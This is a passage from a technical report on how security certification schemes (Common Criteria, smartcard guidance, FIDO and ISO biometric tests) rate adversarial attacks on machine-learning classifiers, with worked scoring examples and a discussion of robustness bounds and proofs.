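Scoring attacks one at a time can also give a product too high a rating. According to the handbook, several weaknesses together may justify a lower rating than any one of them would alone, because one can make another easier to exploit. For example, a customer who uses queries to build a close copy of the model can then prepare attacks on the copy, where the rate limit doesn't apply.

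A buyer may not learn about the attack that uses the weights. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, only requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities in the next band above the level tested, which is Enhanced-Basic for a level 2 evaluation. The 18-point attack is in the Moderate band, so the evaluator could leave it out, even though it would become the easiest attack if the weights leaked. FMV reasons that evaluators typically don't recognise such demanding attacks. That argument is weaker for a model, because computing an attack from the weights is the obvious thing to try.

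### Evaluators know more than attackers

A laboratory that holds the weights may need only minutes to find an image that makes the model fail, but it scores the attack by what an outsider would need. The outsider needs either the weights, which add 11 points, or many days of queries, and the evaluator has to work out which route scores lower.

Estimating how many attempts an attacker needs is easier for a pass number than for a model, because it can be calculated from the number of possible pass numbers, which follows from the design documents. A model's weights don't reveal how many queries a black-box attacker will need, so the laboratory would also have to run query attacks. Even then, a better attack could later need far fewer queries.

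According to the handbook, evaluators should also check the developer's claims about how many attempts are possible per minute, by testing or independent analysis. For the web service, the laboratory should try to get round the 20-query limit, for example by opening several accounts.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on input from the smartcard industry, tells laboratories to rate how difficult an attack would be for people outside the laboratory, even if the laboratory has kept a finished method from an earlier evaluation. An evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, but may estimate that a real attack would take longer. The developer can challenge the estimate, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluator cannot agree.

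### Finding an attack and repeating it

The smartcard guidance also splits each attack into identification and exploitation. Identification is the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card, and the guidance assumes that a different attacker does this with step-by-step instructions from the first. The evaluator scores the two parts separately and adds the scores, whereas the general handbook gives the whole attack a single score.

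Scoring identification and exploitation separately is useful. Work that takes between a week and a month scores 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation, and needing an expert scores 5 and 4. Suppose an expert spends three weeks with the car camera unit and finds a sticker pattern that hides a stop sign. Identification then scores 8 points for time and expertise. If the pattern works on every car, the next person only has to print it, which takes less than an hour and no skill, so exploitation adds no points.

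If each car had a sufficiently different model, every new attacker would need an expert and another three weeks. Exploitation would then add 10 points, for a total of 18. The general handbook would give 10 points for time and expertise in both cases, so a carmaker would get no credit for making each attack start from scratch. (The two point scales differ, so these totals should not go into the general table of bands.)

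Under the guidance's rule for secrets that many products share, exploitation earns no points if identification reveals a master key common to all the cards. Model weights that are identical in every camera unit are similar to such a key. A certification body that applied the rule to them would give the carmaker little credit for the difficulty of opening a second unit.

How long a secret must last also depends on the product. If a bank can deactivate a lost card's key within days, an attack that takes a week is useless, but an attack on a key that works across the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A web service that often replaces its model is closer to the bank card, provided that pictures that fooled the old model do not fool the new one. A camera that keeps the same model for years is closer to the system-wide key.

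The EU certification scheme's own version, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), keeps the same split. The European Commission adopted an earlier version in January 2024 but had not yet adopted this one when ENISA published it. Neither text covers cameras or web services, so an evaluator of the sign classifier could borrow the reasoning but would need the certification body's approval to use the points.

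### Does the scale fit machine learning?

The handbook describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments to suit the technology. Some values rise sharply from one level to the next. For example, going from just under a month of access to just over it raises the opportunity points from 4 to 10, enough to move most attacks up at least one band. Evaluators can choose values in between, but then two laboratories may well reach different verdicts on the same model.

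A single total also hides where the points come from. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning in autonomous vehicles, uses four separate values for the attacker's effort and the damage because its developers found that no single value could represent the effort. For the sign classifier, the 18 points for the attack with the weights depend mostly on a secret that could leak suddenly, while the 20 points for slow queries depend on how the operator runs the service. A buyer would learn more from the five individual scores than from either total.

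The scale also has no factor for how often an attack succeeds. The evaluator sorts attacks into successful and unsuccessful ones, which works well for a stolen key, but robust accuracy is a share of inputs. If a model still classifies 95% of altered pictures correctly, it is unclear whether the attack failed or succeeded on the other 5%. Evaluators may consider an attack's reliance on unlikely chance when they justify a rating, but the table gives them no points for it. The security target has to define what counts as a failure, or the score means little.

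The vulnerability analysis excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, and the laboratory examines only whether the developer implemented the algorithm correctly. This is reasonable because most products use a few standard algorithms that cryptographers around the world have tried to break for years. The exclusion covers only cryptography, and for everything else the rule is that "if an attack is possible, then it is to be considered". Models should not get the same exclusion, though a supplier might argue that the sign classifier is also just a correctly implemented algorithm. The classifier's weights are new and may be secret, and no outside community has examined them.

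*ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, calls for a separate attack potential table for image recognition with deep learning. According to the proposal, laboratories cannot apply the general table to such products without changes or extra guidance. The new table would use terms from machine-learning research, such as computing time, the minimum number of queries and how visible the changes to the image are.

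The proposal is partly meant to reduce workload. About 2,750 papers published from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title and another 613 had "poisoning attacks", compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness. A laboratory with a few months for an evaluation cannot study all of these papers, so it needs a quick way to exclude attacks that are too demanding for the level it is testing.

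The proposal ties types of attack to levels of risk. Laboratories would concentrate on black-box attacks when the risk is low. They would concentrate on attacks that work on physical objects when the risk is significant, as with an automated cashier that recognises groceries, and on white-box attacks when the risk is high, as with self-driving cars.

That shortcut could miss the easiest attack. If the weights are on the internet, anyone can perform a white-box attack with little effort, so it belongs in the Basic band. A laboratory would miss this attack if it skipped white-box testing of the publisher's model because its users face little risk. It would be better to decide first who can get the weights and then choose the attacks. For cars, the proposal's choice of white-box attacks seems right.

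Laboratories cannot use the new table yet. In March 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) listed the project, ISO/IEC 25959, at the working-draft stage, alongside a related project on evaluating AI functions, ISO/IEC 26160. The same working group is studying whether the target of evaluation, a concept it developed for products on the customer's premises, suits cloud services and AI. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk planned for October by an editor of ISO/IEC 25959, describes the attack scenarios as still in development. Trying out the scores on a model product was only a possible later project.

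### A simpler rating from France

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), from Hub France IA's working group on AI security, rates the "technical ease" of an attack on an AI system as the average of five scores from 1 to 3, for time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. A higher score means an easier attack, the reverse of the Common Criteria. An attack on a public chatbot that anyone can carry out within a day, without skills or inside knowledge, scores 3 on all five.

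The comparison below applies the two methods to the sign classifier, again only as an illustration. It lists the five ratings in the order given above.

| Attack | Common Criteria points | Hub France IA ratings | Average | Technical ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a public model | 4 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.6 | High |
| Unrestricted queries over two weeks | 9 | 1, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
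| Queries slowed by a rate limit | 20 | 1, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Closely held weights | 18 | 3, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 2.0 | Medium |
| The same weights, now public | 7 | 3, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 2.6 | High |

Both methods account for the leak of the weights, but the French rating does not distinguish two weeks of queries from two months, because anything from several weeks to several months counts as "long". One serious obstacle also has little effect on the French rating because it is an average. An attack that requires administrator rights but is otherwise trivial still averages 2.6 and counts as easy.

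These limits are acceptable for the rating's purpose, which is to help organisations understand and prepare for attacks. Hub France IA also give each attack a separate rating for impact, which attack potential does not cover. They describe their scales as subjective and ask readers to adapt them. A certificate, however, needs a threshold that different laboratories apply in the same way, and a three-step average is too coarse for that.

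### Scores go out of date

Hub France IA call their time rating "particularly fragile", because an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may take less now. This is the practitioners' judgement rather than a measurement, but it applies equally to attack potential. According to the Common Criteria handbook, freely available tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks that once required an expert. In smartcard evaluations, once certification bodies decide that an attack is mature, the time and expertise needed to develop it no longer add points to its score.

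AI tools speed this up because they can write and debug much of the code needed to attack a model. If a layman can use them to run the slow query attack, the 3 points for expertise disappear and the total falls from 20 to 17. The web service could then pass level 3 at most, instead of level 4. If a layman can also do the expert's work in the attack with the weights, that total falls from 18 to 12, which leaves only levels 1 and 2.

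The tools do not shorten the 40 days that the rate limit imposes unless they also find an attack that needs fewer queries. Points based on a limit the operator enforces should therefore stay valid longer than points for the expertise an attack requires. For a product that will be used for years, an evaluator could reasonably score expertise as 0 from the start and check which level the model still passes.

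## Biometric products, where learned components are already certified

The points table for attacks on image recognition is still a draft, but laboratories already run certification tests on the learned components that recognise faces and fingerprints to unlock phones and confirm people's identity online. Most of these now use models trained on large collections of images. The certification schemes define an attacker and limit how often that attacker may succeed, and a certificate for the sign classifier would have to do the same.

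### Showing the sensor a fake

In a presentation attack, the attacker tries to mislead the system by putting something in front of the sensor, such as a printed photograph or a gelatine fingertip. The stickers on the stop sign work the same way.

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts as the real person. Laboratories calculate it separately for each kind of fake. The rate covers the whole product, so an attack counts as stopped whether the product detected the fake or just found that it didn't match the real person well enough.

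The false accept rate, which is easy to confuse with IAPAR, measures how often the system accepts a stranger who shows their own face or finger. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) warns that this rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. A phone with a false accept rate of one in 10,000 could still unlock for a photograph of its owner.

### How the FIDO programme tests fakes

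The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords. Its accredited laboratories test biometric products, and the alliance certifies those that pass. Version 4.1 of its requirements covers both recognisers built into devices such as phones and online services that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

The requirements sort fakes into three levels. For faces, they look like this:

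| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Skill | Layman | Proficient | Expert |
| Source material | A photo from social media | A video or a high-quality photo | A high-quality photo and 3D information |
| Examples | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen | Paper mask, video on a screen | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face |
| Deepfake videos | Cheap tool, one photo | Cheap tool, several images or video frames | More sophisticated tool |
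| Kinds tested | 6 | 8 | None |

A fake's level is the highest level that any of these factors reaches. The alliance added the deepfake videos to levels A and B in August 2023. They are still presentation attacks, because the laboratory plays them on a screen in front of the camera.

For the test, the vendor supplies the product with its acceptance threshold fixed. The laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one fake of each person for each of the 14 kinds, 210 in all. It checks the fakes' quality, for example by trying them on a recogniser that has no defence against fakes. It then presents each fake to the product ten times, for 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 in total.

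A device can pass at BioLevel 1, which allows an IAPAR of 15% (at most 22 of the 150 attempts), or at BioLevel 2, which allows 7% (at most 10). It must meet the limit for every kind of fake. The identity services must stay within 7% for each kind and 4% overall, which is 84 of the 2,100 attempts.

A draft from January 2018 set much looser limits, allowing almost 20% for most kinds of fake and almost 50% for the rest. The alliance adopted the 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% level a year later.

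### One pass decision, worked through

Suppose a phone accepts 10 of the 150 attempts with paper masks and does better against the other 13 kinds of fake. Its IAPAR for paper masks is 6.7%, so it passes BioLevel 2. If it had accepted one more mask, the rate would have been 7.3% and the phone would have failed.

With only 150 attempts, the true rate could easily be above 7%. If the attempts were independent, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval would be about 9%. The FIDO Alliance uses this kind of upper bound for the false accept rate but judges IAPAR on the plain count. If the same rule applied to IAPAR, the phone could accept at most seven masks and still pass. Under the actual rule, a phone with a true rate of 10% for paper masks would pass that part of the test about one time in nine.

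The alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit, because results vary from one test to the next. For example, a phone with a true rate of 5% for every kind of fake would have about an 86% chance of exceeding the limit for at least one of the 14 kinds. A phone that passes is therefore unlikely to be mediocre against all of them, but it could be weak against one.

The attempts are not really independent either, because the laboratory uses each fake ten times. If one person's mask worked every time and the other 14 masks never did, the phone would again accept 10 of 150 and pass, even though one of the 15 test subjects had no protection against a paper mask. An outside buyer may not be able to check for this, because only the vendor is allowed to share the laboratory's report with anyone besides the alliance.

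The limit also applies to a single attempt, while a thief usually gets several. If a phone allows five tries before it asks for a PIN, an IAPAR of 7% gives the thief about a 30% chance of getting in, and 15% gives about 56%, again assuming independent attempts. If a fake works only on some people, the thief's average chance would be lower, but those people would be at greater risk.

### The Common Criteria module for unlocking devices

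A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, which a developer can adopt in a security target. Biometric iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) extends the profile for mobile devices to cover unlocking by face, eye, fingerprint or vein. Biometric iTC is a group of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics. Its latest draft, version 2.1, dates from January 2026 and describes four attackers:

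- The casual attacker just tries their own face or finger.
- The scripted attacker follows public instructions for making a fake.
- The intentional attacker has more specialised knowledge and more time to prepare.
- The targeted attacker prepares a fake using specific knowledge of the device's owner.

The casual attacker is the only one that every evaluation must cover. Developers choose whether to claim any resistance to fakes, and may state "no PAD" (no presentation attack detection). A phone could therefore be certified even if nobody tested its face unlock with a photograph. If the developer claims resistance, the limit on the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is 15% for the scripted attacker and 7% for the intentional and targeted ones. The security target states the claimed level.

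The laboratory makes its fakes from a toolbox, a set of recipes for each type of sensor. Common Criteria's *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022), written for an earlier version of the module, explains how to use them. The recipes come from research papers and the group's own experience. For each test, the evaluator makes three fakes from each of three people and presents each fake ten times. A fake that succeeds twice gets ten more tries, and the product fails if any single fake succeeds three times.

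This rule would catch the mask that always works on one person if that person were among the three test subjects. FIDO's larger group is more likely to include such a person, but its rule hides the result by averaging it with the others. A better test would combine FIDO's 15 subjects with a limit for each fake.

Products that pass go on to a penetration test, which lasts up to a week. The evaluator picks the most promising fakes, improves them using research papers and tries them as often as time allows. The evaluator can therefore learn from the product's responses, as a real attacker would. The security target must name the toolbox version, according to Biometric iTC, so a buyer can look up which fakes the laboratory had to try.

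### What the module leaves out

The basic module covers only unlocking a device. It excludes payments and online banking, although the add-ons for the intentional and targeted attackers are closer to those uses. The toolbox covers only artificial fakes, so the laboratory does not test natural body parts, such as a dead person's eye.

The add-ons also limit what the attacker knows. They state that "zero- or limited-knowledge attacks are what is expected", with the attacker showing the system a fake instead of attacking its design. They claim AVA_VAN levels 2 and 3, but drop the design evidence that these levels normally require. At level 3, this includes the source code. A buyer who sees "AVA_VAN.3" might reasonably assume that the evaluator studied how the product detects fakes, when the evaluator may only have tested it from outside. (The module also rates fakes on a table of its own, so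 its attack potential bands do not necessarily match the general ones.)

The module does protect the inside of the device, by requiring the phone to process biometric data in a separate, restricted environment. The main operating system must not be able to reach the link between the sensor and this environment, which has to keep the code and data loaded into it confidential. If the model's weights are there, they should be kept confidential too, but this depends on the evaluation of the phone, not on the tests with fakes.

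These schemes draw on two families of international standards. ISO/IEC 30107 deals with presentation attacks. Its third part covers testing and reporting, including IAPAR, and its fourth adapts the tests to mobile devices. ISO/IEC 19989 applies the Common Criteria to biometric systems, with one part on recognition performance and another on detecting fakes. It leaves most other attacks to general IT security evaluation. ISO/IEC 19792, a separate standard on the principles of biometric evaluation, has a similarly limited scope and excludes requirements on databases and communication channels (ISO/IEC, 2025).

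### Attacks that bypass the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the picture after the sensor has captured it and before the recogniser analyses it. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, gives the example of a virtual webcam, a program that passes off a deepfake video as live camera footage. An attacker can also run a phone app in an emulator or intercept the app's calls to the camera.

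The attacker needs a different kind of access for this. A thief with someone else's phone would have to break into the protected link between its sensor and its recogniser. A fraudster opening a bank account online uses their own computer and camera, so there is nothing to break into. The sign classifier's web customers don't need to break in either, because they upload files.

Injection also changes which perturbations an attacker can use. A mask or sticker has to work through a camera lens, but an injected image can contain any pixel values the attacker chooses. The tiny computed changes that researchers study are therefore much more practical in an injection attack than in a presentation attack.

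FIDO's programme for identity services does not yet test resistance to injection attacks. The vendor has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation. The FIDO Alliance says later versions may add penetration testing. For now, the certificate is weak evidence that a service resists injection, the attack a remote fraudster is best placed to carry out.

One common defence is to set the user a random task, such as repeating a phrase or holding still while the screen flashes different colours. The alliance considers the right response difficult to fake on the spot. ISO/IEC is less confident, noting that face-swapping software lets attackers make the requested movements themselves while showing the victim's face. Both could be right, since simple head movements seem easier to fake than reflected light. A vendor that relies on such tasks should still have them tested.

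The ISO/IEC draft sets out how a laboratory could test biometric products against injection attacks. At the "substantial" level, the laboratory tries at least ten kinds of injected material and two injection methods, with 25 person-days for the whole evaluation. At the "high" level, it tries at least 15 kinds and three methods, with 30 person-days. It also runs at least 300 genuine transactions to check that the product doesn't resist attacks simply by rejecting everyone.

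Under this draft, a product fails if an attack works once and the laboratory can repeat it, unless the attack is too demanding for the level being tested. This is much stricter than a 7% limit on the share of successful attacks, and there is a good reason for it. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that injection attacks are far easier to scale up than presentation attacks, which people mostly carry out by hand.

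The draft scores attacks in two phases, discovery and exploitation, much like the smartcard guidance. For example, an attacker with moderate skill might spend two days getting a deepfake past an identity service with a virtual webcam, using public information and a photograph from social media. This scores 4 points for discovery. Repeating the attack takes a layperson a few hours and adds 3 points for exploitation. The total of 7 is below the lowest band, so the service fails.

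The scale also gives points for obtaining secret weights. If an expert who has them spends three weeks computing a video that the model accepts, discovery scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 6 for critical information. If somebody with moderate skill can then repeat the attack within a day, exploitation adds 5, for a total of 22. At the "substantial" level, any successful attack that scores less than 40 counts against the service, so it would fail even though its weights were closely guarded.

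But the laboratory has to find this attack first. Under the draft, it may use source code and other confidential material, but the only document it must have is the security target. A laboratory without the weights could miss the attack and pass the service.

The ISO/IEC standard is still a draft. It builds on *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification with the same scope from the European standards body CEN. In July 2026, Biometric Update described the CEN specification as the only formal one in operation for showing resistance to injection attacks. Another European standard, ETSI 119 461, already requires identity services to test for these attacks.

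Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by the testing laboratory iBeta, gives 2027 as the planned publication date for the international standard. iBeta's tests use virtual webcams and emulators at level 2, and modified phone operating systems at level 3. A further project, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will cover how to test and report deepfake detection.

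### Would a fake computed from the weights get through?

Neither the FIDO tests nor the Common Criteria toolbox measures how well a product resists an attacker who has the model's weights, because the laboratory tests from outside with known kinds of fake. An IAPAR of 5% for paper masks applies only to masks made the way the laboratory made them. An attacker with the weights could search for a pattern to print on the mask that the model accepts more often, and the tests don't establish an upper limit on that acceptance rate.

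The schemes have sensible reasons for testing this way. The FIDO Alliance concentrates on attacks that need little expertise, and somebody who steals a phone is more likely to have a photograph of the owner than a copy of the model. Fixed recipes also help laboratories reach comparable results. If each laboratory searched for the best possible fake, a pass might depend mainly on the skill of the laboratory's researchers.

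FIDO laboratories must give the vendor the recipes for the fakes, along with the materials and procedures, well before the test. A vendor could train its model on these fakes, and a low IAPAR might then partly reflect that training. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight level B kinds of fake to the product's technology, which helps, but the vendor sees those recipes in advance too. The result would be more convincing if the laboratory held back a few kinds of fake until the day of the test.

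The assumption that an attacker has limited knowledge is also less safe than it looks when anyone can buy the product. FIDO treats information about the product as public and access to it as easy. An attacker can buy the same model of phone, enrol a willing friend and try out fakes for weeks. The limit on attempts is little obstacle, because the attacker knows this phone's PIN. If a fake of the friend works well, the attacker can make one of the victim in the same way. Finding a fake that works becomes easier still if the attacker also extracts the weights and every phone of that model shares them.

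A certificate can still make a useful claim on this evidence if it names the types of fake it covers, since "resists presentation attacks" is too broad. A laboratory can test the claim "resists printed photographs, paper masks and videos shown on a screen, within the stated limits" without seeing the weights.

The carmaker could use the same approach for the camera unit. A toolbox for road signs might contain stickers, graffiti, dirt and printed overlays, with a fixed number of signs and a limit for each kind of alteration. The result would be good evidence about how well the unit resists a passer-by with a few stickers, but poor evidence about how well it resists an owner who used its weights to design them.

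## Which claims a robustness figure can support

A car owner who has extracted the model's weights can do everything a passer-by with stickers can, and more. Comparing what attackers can do shows which robustness figures for one attacker also apply to another, and whether those figures can support the claim on a certificate.

### Ordering attackers

One attacker is at least as strong as another if it can do everything the other can. Under the access assumption, it must have at least the same reach, knowledge, permitted input changes and effort. A white-box attacker with enough computing time is at least as strong as a customer who sends queries and is limited to the same perturbation set, because the white-box attacker can query a private copy of the model.

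A model's true robust accuracy, measured against the best attack open to a given attacker, is never higher against a stronger attacker, who can always fall back on the weaker one's attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, expresses the same idea as a formula:

robustness = 1 − (the highest risk from any attack in the family)

Adding attacks to the family can raise the highest risk but cannot lower it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, draw the practical conclusion that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not vice versa.

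### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Laboratories can rarely compute the true robust accuracy of a large model, so they work with bounds. An attack that fools the model on a photograph shows that the model is not robust on that photograph, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust, because a better attack may exist. An attack test therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which also holds for every stronger attacker.

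*New CleverHans Feature* (2018) describes a simple way to tighten this bound by counting a photograph as a failure if any attack fools the model on it. Suppose that, out of ten photographs, one attack fools the model on photographs 1 to 3 and another on photographs 3 to 5. Robust accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but 50% when both are counted.

Robustness proofs give a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack. According to a theorem in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), an attacker who stays within the permitted limit cannot reduce accuracy below the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. This bound also holds for every weaker attacker.

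A certificate of resistance needs a lower bound, because the buyer wants to know that the product is at least as robust as the certificate states. An attack test can only disprove such a claim.

Common Criteria evaluations rely on failed attacks, which are reasonable evidence if the search was thorough. Failed attacks can support the statement that a laboratory found no successful attack rated below 20 points, but they do not establish the much stronger claim that a model will classify at least 52% of altered pictures correctly.

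### A worked example with 1,000 photographs

Suppose a laboratory tests the sign classifier on 1,000 photographs, using the same perturbation set throughout. The model classifies 900 correctly without an attack. Of these, it still classifies 780 correctly under a black-box attack and 520 under a white-box attack. For 410 of them, a proof shows that no perturbation in the set can cause a misclassification.

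| Photographs | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 100 | 100 |
| The laboratory's attack works | 380 | 120 |
| Undecided | 110 | 370 |
| A proof rules out any attack | 410 | 410 |

On these photographs, the true robust accuracy is between 41% and 52% against the white-box attacker and between 41% and 78% against the black-box attacker. The lower bound is 41% for both because the proof covers every change in the perturbation set, whoever chooses it. The 52% upper bound does not apply to the black-box attacker, because an attacker without the weights might never find some of the failures.

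The laboratory can then compare these ranges with the minimum that a security target promises:

| Promised robust accuracy | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40% | Proved | Proved |
| At least 50% | Undecided | Undecided |
| At least 60% | False | Undecided |
| At least 80% | False | False |

The laboratory should also compare the results photograph by photograph. If the black-box attack worked on 15 photographs that survived the white-box attack, the white-box upper bound would fall from 52% to 50.5%, because the stronger attacker could have used the same changes. If either attack worked on one of the 410 proved photographs, the proof, the software or the test would contain an error. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a similar check on totals. Accuracy under attack stayed above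 the proved accuracy at every attack size, which is consistent with a correct proof but does not confirm one.

Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a proof of robustness for an input. A reported robust accuracy of 52% already allows for failures, so one more successful attack does not refute it in the same way.

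These bounds apply only to the photographs in the test. Carlini and colleagues consider this a key limitation of robustness proofs, which generally cover specific examples and guarantee nothing about others. To say something about new photographs, the laboratory has to treat the 1,000 as a random sample. The 95% margin of error at 41% is then

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

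Adding a similar margin at the upper end gives a white-box range of roughly 38% to 55% for new photographs. Halving the margin would take about 4,000 photographs. The calculation assumes that new photographs come from the same source as the test set, so it would not cover snow-covered signs if the laboratory photographed only clean ones.

A real attacker may also choose which sign to attack. Jung and Szyller note that an average does not describe the inputs that are easiest to attack. An attacker who needs only one stop sign to fail would look for a sign like the 380 on which the white-box attack worked, so a robust accuracy of 52% does not mean a 52% chance of stopping that attacker. If the security target specifies protection for each sign, an average is the wrong measure.

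### Attackers who cannot be ordered

Two attackers with different perturbation sets often can't be ranked by strength. In the earlier three-feature example, the stop sign scored 0.10, and shifting every feature by 0.1 made the model fail. A proof can instead limit the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 have a length of about 0.71, so no change shorter than 0.10 / 0.71, or about 0.14, can alter the answer.

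The supplier could therefore truthfully report a proof of robustness up to 0.14 for a photograph that fails at 0.1. The successful attack shifts three features by 0.1 each, so its length is about 0.17, which is beyond the range of the proof. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, because the proof also covers a shift of 0.13 in one feature, which exceeds the attacker's limit of 0.1 per feature.

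Published figures can have the same problem. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares an attack that limits the change to each feature with a proof that limits the overall length of the change, using the same number for both limits. The attack figure counts only inputs that the model initially classified correctly, while the proof figure counts all inputs. The paper acknowledges both differences and presents the comparison as a consistency check. In the photograph example, changing the denominator alone would raise the black-box figure from 78% (780 out of 1,000) to 87% (780 out of 900).

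Some attacks use changes outside the usual perturbation sets. Maloyan's thesis proves a bound on vulnerability for attacks that stay within a stated distance of the original input, but for prompt injection, which adds instructions to a language model's input, it gives only a curve fitted to experimental results. Similarly, a proof about small pixel shifts is poor evidence of robustness to large stickers.

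One attacker may also know more about a system while another can query it more. A thief who copies the classifier's weights but has no camera unit can compute damaging changes to pictures directly, but does not know how the unit crops pictures or filters suspicious ones. An owner with a sealed unit does not know the weights, but can try thousands of altered pictures on the complete product and see which ones fool it. A robustness figure for one of these attackers therefore does not apply to the other.

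Black-box attackers also vary a lot. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted attackers by whether they can query the model, how much detail its answers contain, and the quality and quantity of the data they start with. An attacker with the training data but no queries and one with queries but no data are both "black-box", and neither is stronger in every respect.

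Measured figures can rank two attackers in the wrong order even when it is clear which is stronger. An attacker who sees a label and its score is at least as strong as one who sees only the label, because the first can ignore the score. Yet when Suya and colleagues compared attacks with up to 100,000 queries, a label-only attack mostly beat the attacks that used scores. A laboratory testing against the stronger attacker should therefore include the weaker attacker's methods, since the stronger attacker can use them too.

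When attackers can't be ranked by their access, the laboratory can test against each separately or assume one attacker with the combined abilities of all of them. In the example above, the combined attacker would have both the weights and the camera unit. A lower bound on robustness against that attacker also holds against the thief and the owner, though it may be too low to be useful.

### When a black-box claim could be stronger

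The true black-box figure in the photograph example could be as high as 78%, so a supplier might reasonably want to claim more than 41%. An ordinary robustness proof cannot justify the higher claim, because it must rule out every failure, however hard it is to find. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) observes that theoretical research has mostly focused on whether adversarial inputs exist, and proposes counting the queries an attacker needs to find them.

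In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) define query complexity as the fewest queries that let some attacker cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attacker could. The attacker must succeed for at least 99% of possible training sets. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning method, but not the training examples. The examples must be hidden because an attacker who had them could often train the same model without making any queries.

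Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the size of the training set to defeat a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Their proof covers an artificial task with points on two parallel lines. They suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far less secure against attackers with few queries. Four queries were enough to recover the three-feature sign classifier, so a robustness claim based on a query limit needs a proof for the type of model in use.

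**Secret randomness.** Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Model weights meet neither condition well, because a retrained model may make similar mistakes and queries can reveal the weights.

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, designed a classifier whose secret works more like a key. They randomly split the classes into two groups, trained a small classifier to tell the groups apart, and repeated this many times with new splits, which gave each class its own secret pattern of group memberships. The system returns the class whose pattern best matches the small classifiers' answers, or declines to answer if none is close. An attacker has to push many of the small classifiers towards another class's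 pattern without knowing that pattern.

Shi and colleagues' proof is a reduction, the usual form of security proof in cryptography. *Formalization of security* (2026) explains that a reduction shows that any attacker who breaks the system could be used to solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. It also limits how much extra time the solution needs. For Shi and colleagues, the hard problem is to find, without any queries, one change that almost always fools a randomly chosen small classifier. They give experimental evidence that this problem is hard but do not prove it.

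The proof also assumes the attacker chooses all the queries in advance. A customer of the web service can look at each answer before choosing the next picture, so the proof would not cover the service's normal use. Shi and colleagues studied attacks with several rounds of queries only by experiment, and they exclude attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries.

Drawing new random numbers for each query avoids a fixed secret. However, *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a model through its answers, warns that an attacker can repeat a query and average the noise away. A proof for such a defence would have to account for repeated queries.

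*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows that limits on an attacker's computing power can in principle protect a classifier even when adversarial inputs exist. The construction attaches a digital signature and the key for checking it to each input, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid.

An attacker who changes the picture must forge a new signature, which would take an infeasible amount of computation. Swapping the checking key for the attacker's own doesn't work either, because an error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that replacing it would exceed the permitted change. Attackers with realistic computing power therefore succeed hardly more often than the classifier ordinarily makes errors. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every signature and succeed much more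 often.

A car's camera may have to classify every sign, so Garg and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the classifier never refuses to answer. Its error rate is almost zero against attackers with limited computing power and one half, no better than a coin toss, against attackers with unlimited power. The protection in these constructions should hold even if the classifier is published, because the classifier contains no signing key and the protection relies on the attacker's limited computing power rather than on secret weights.

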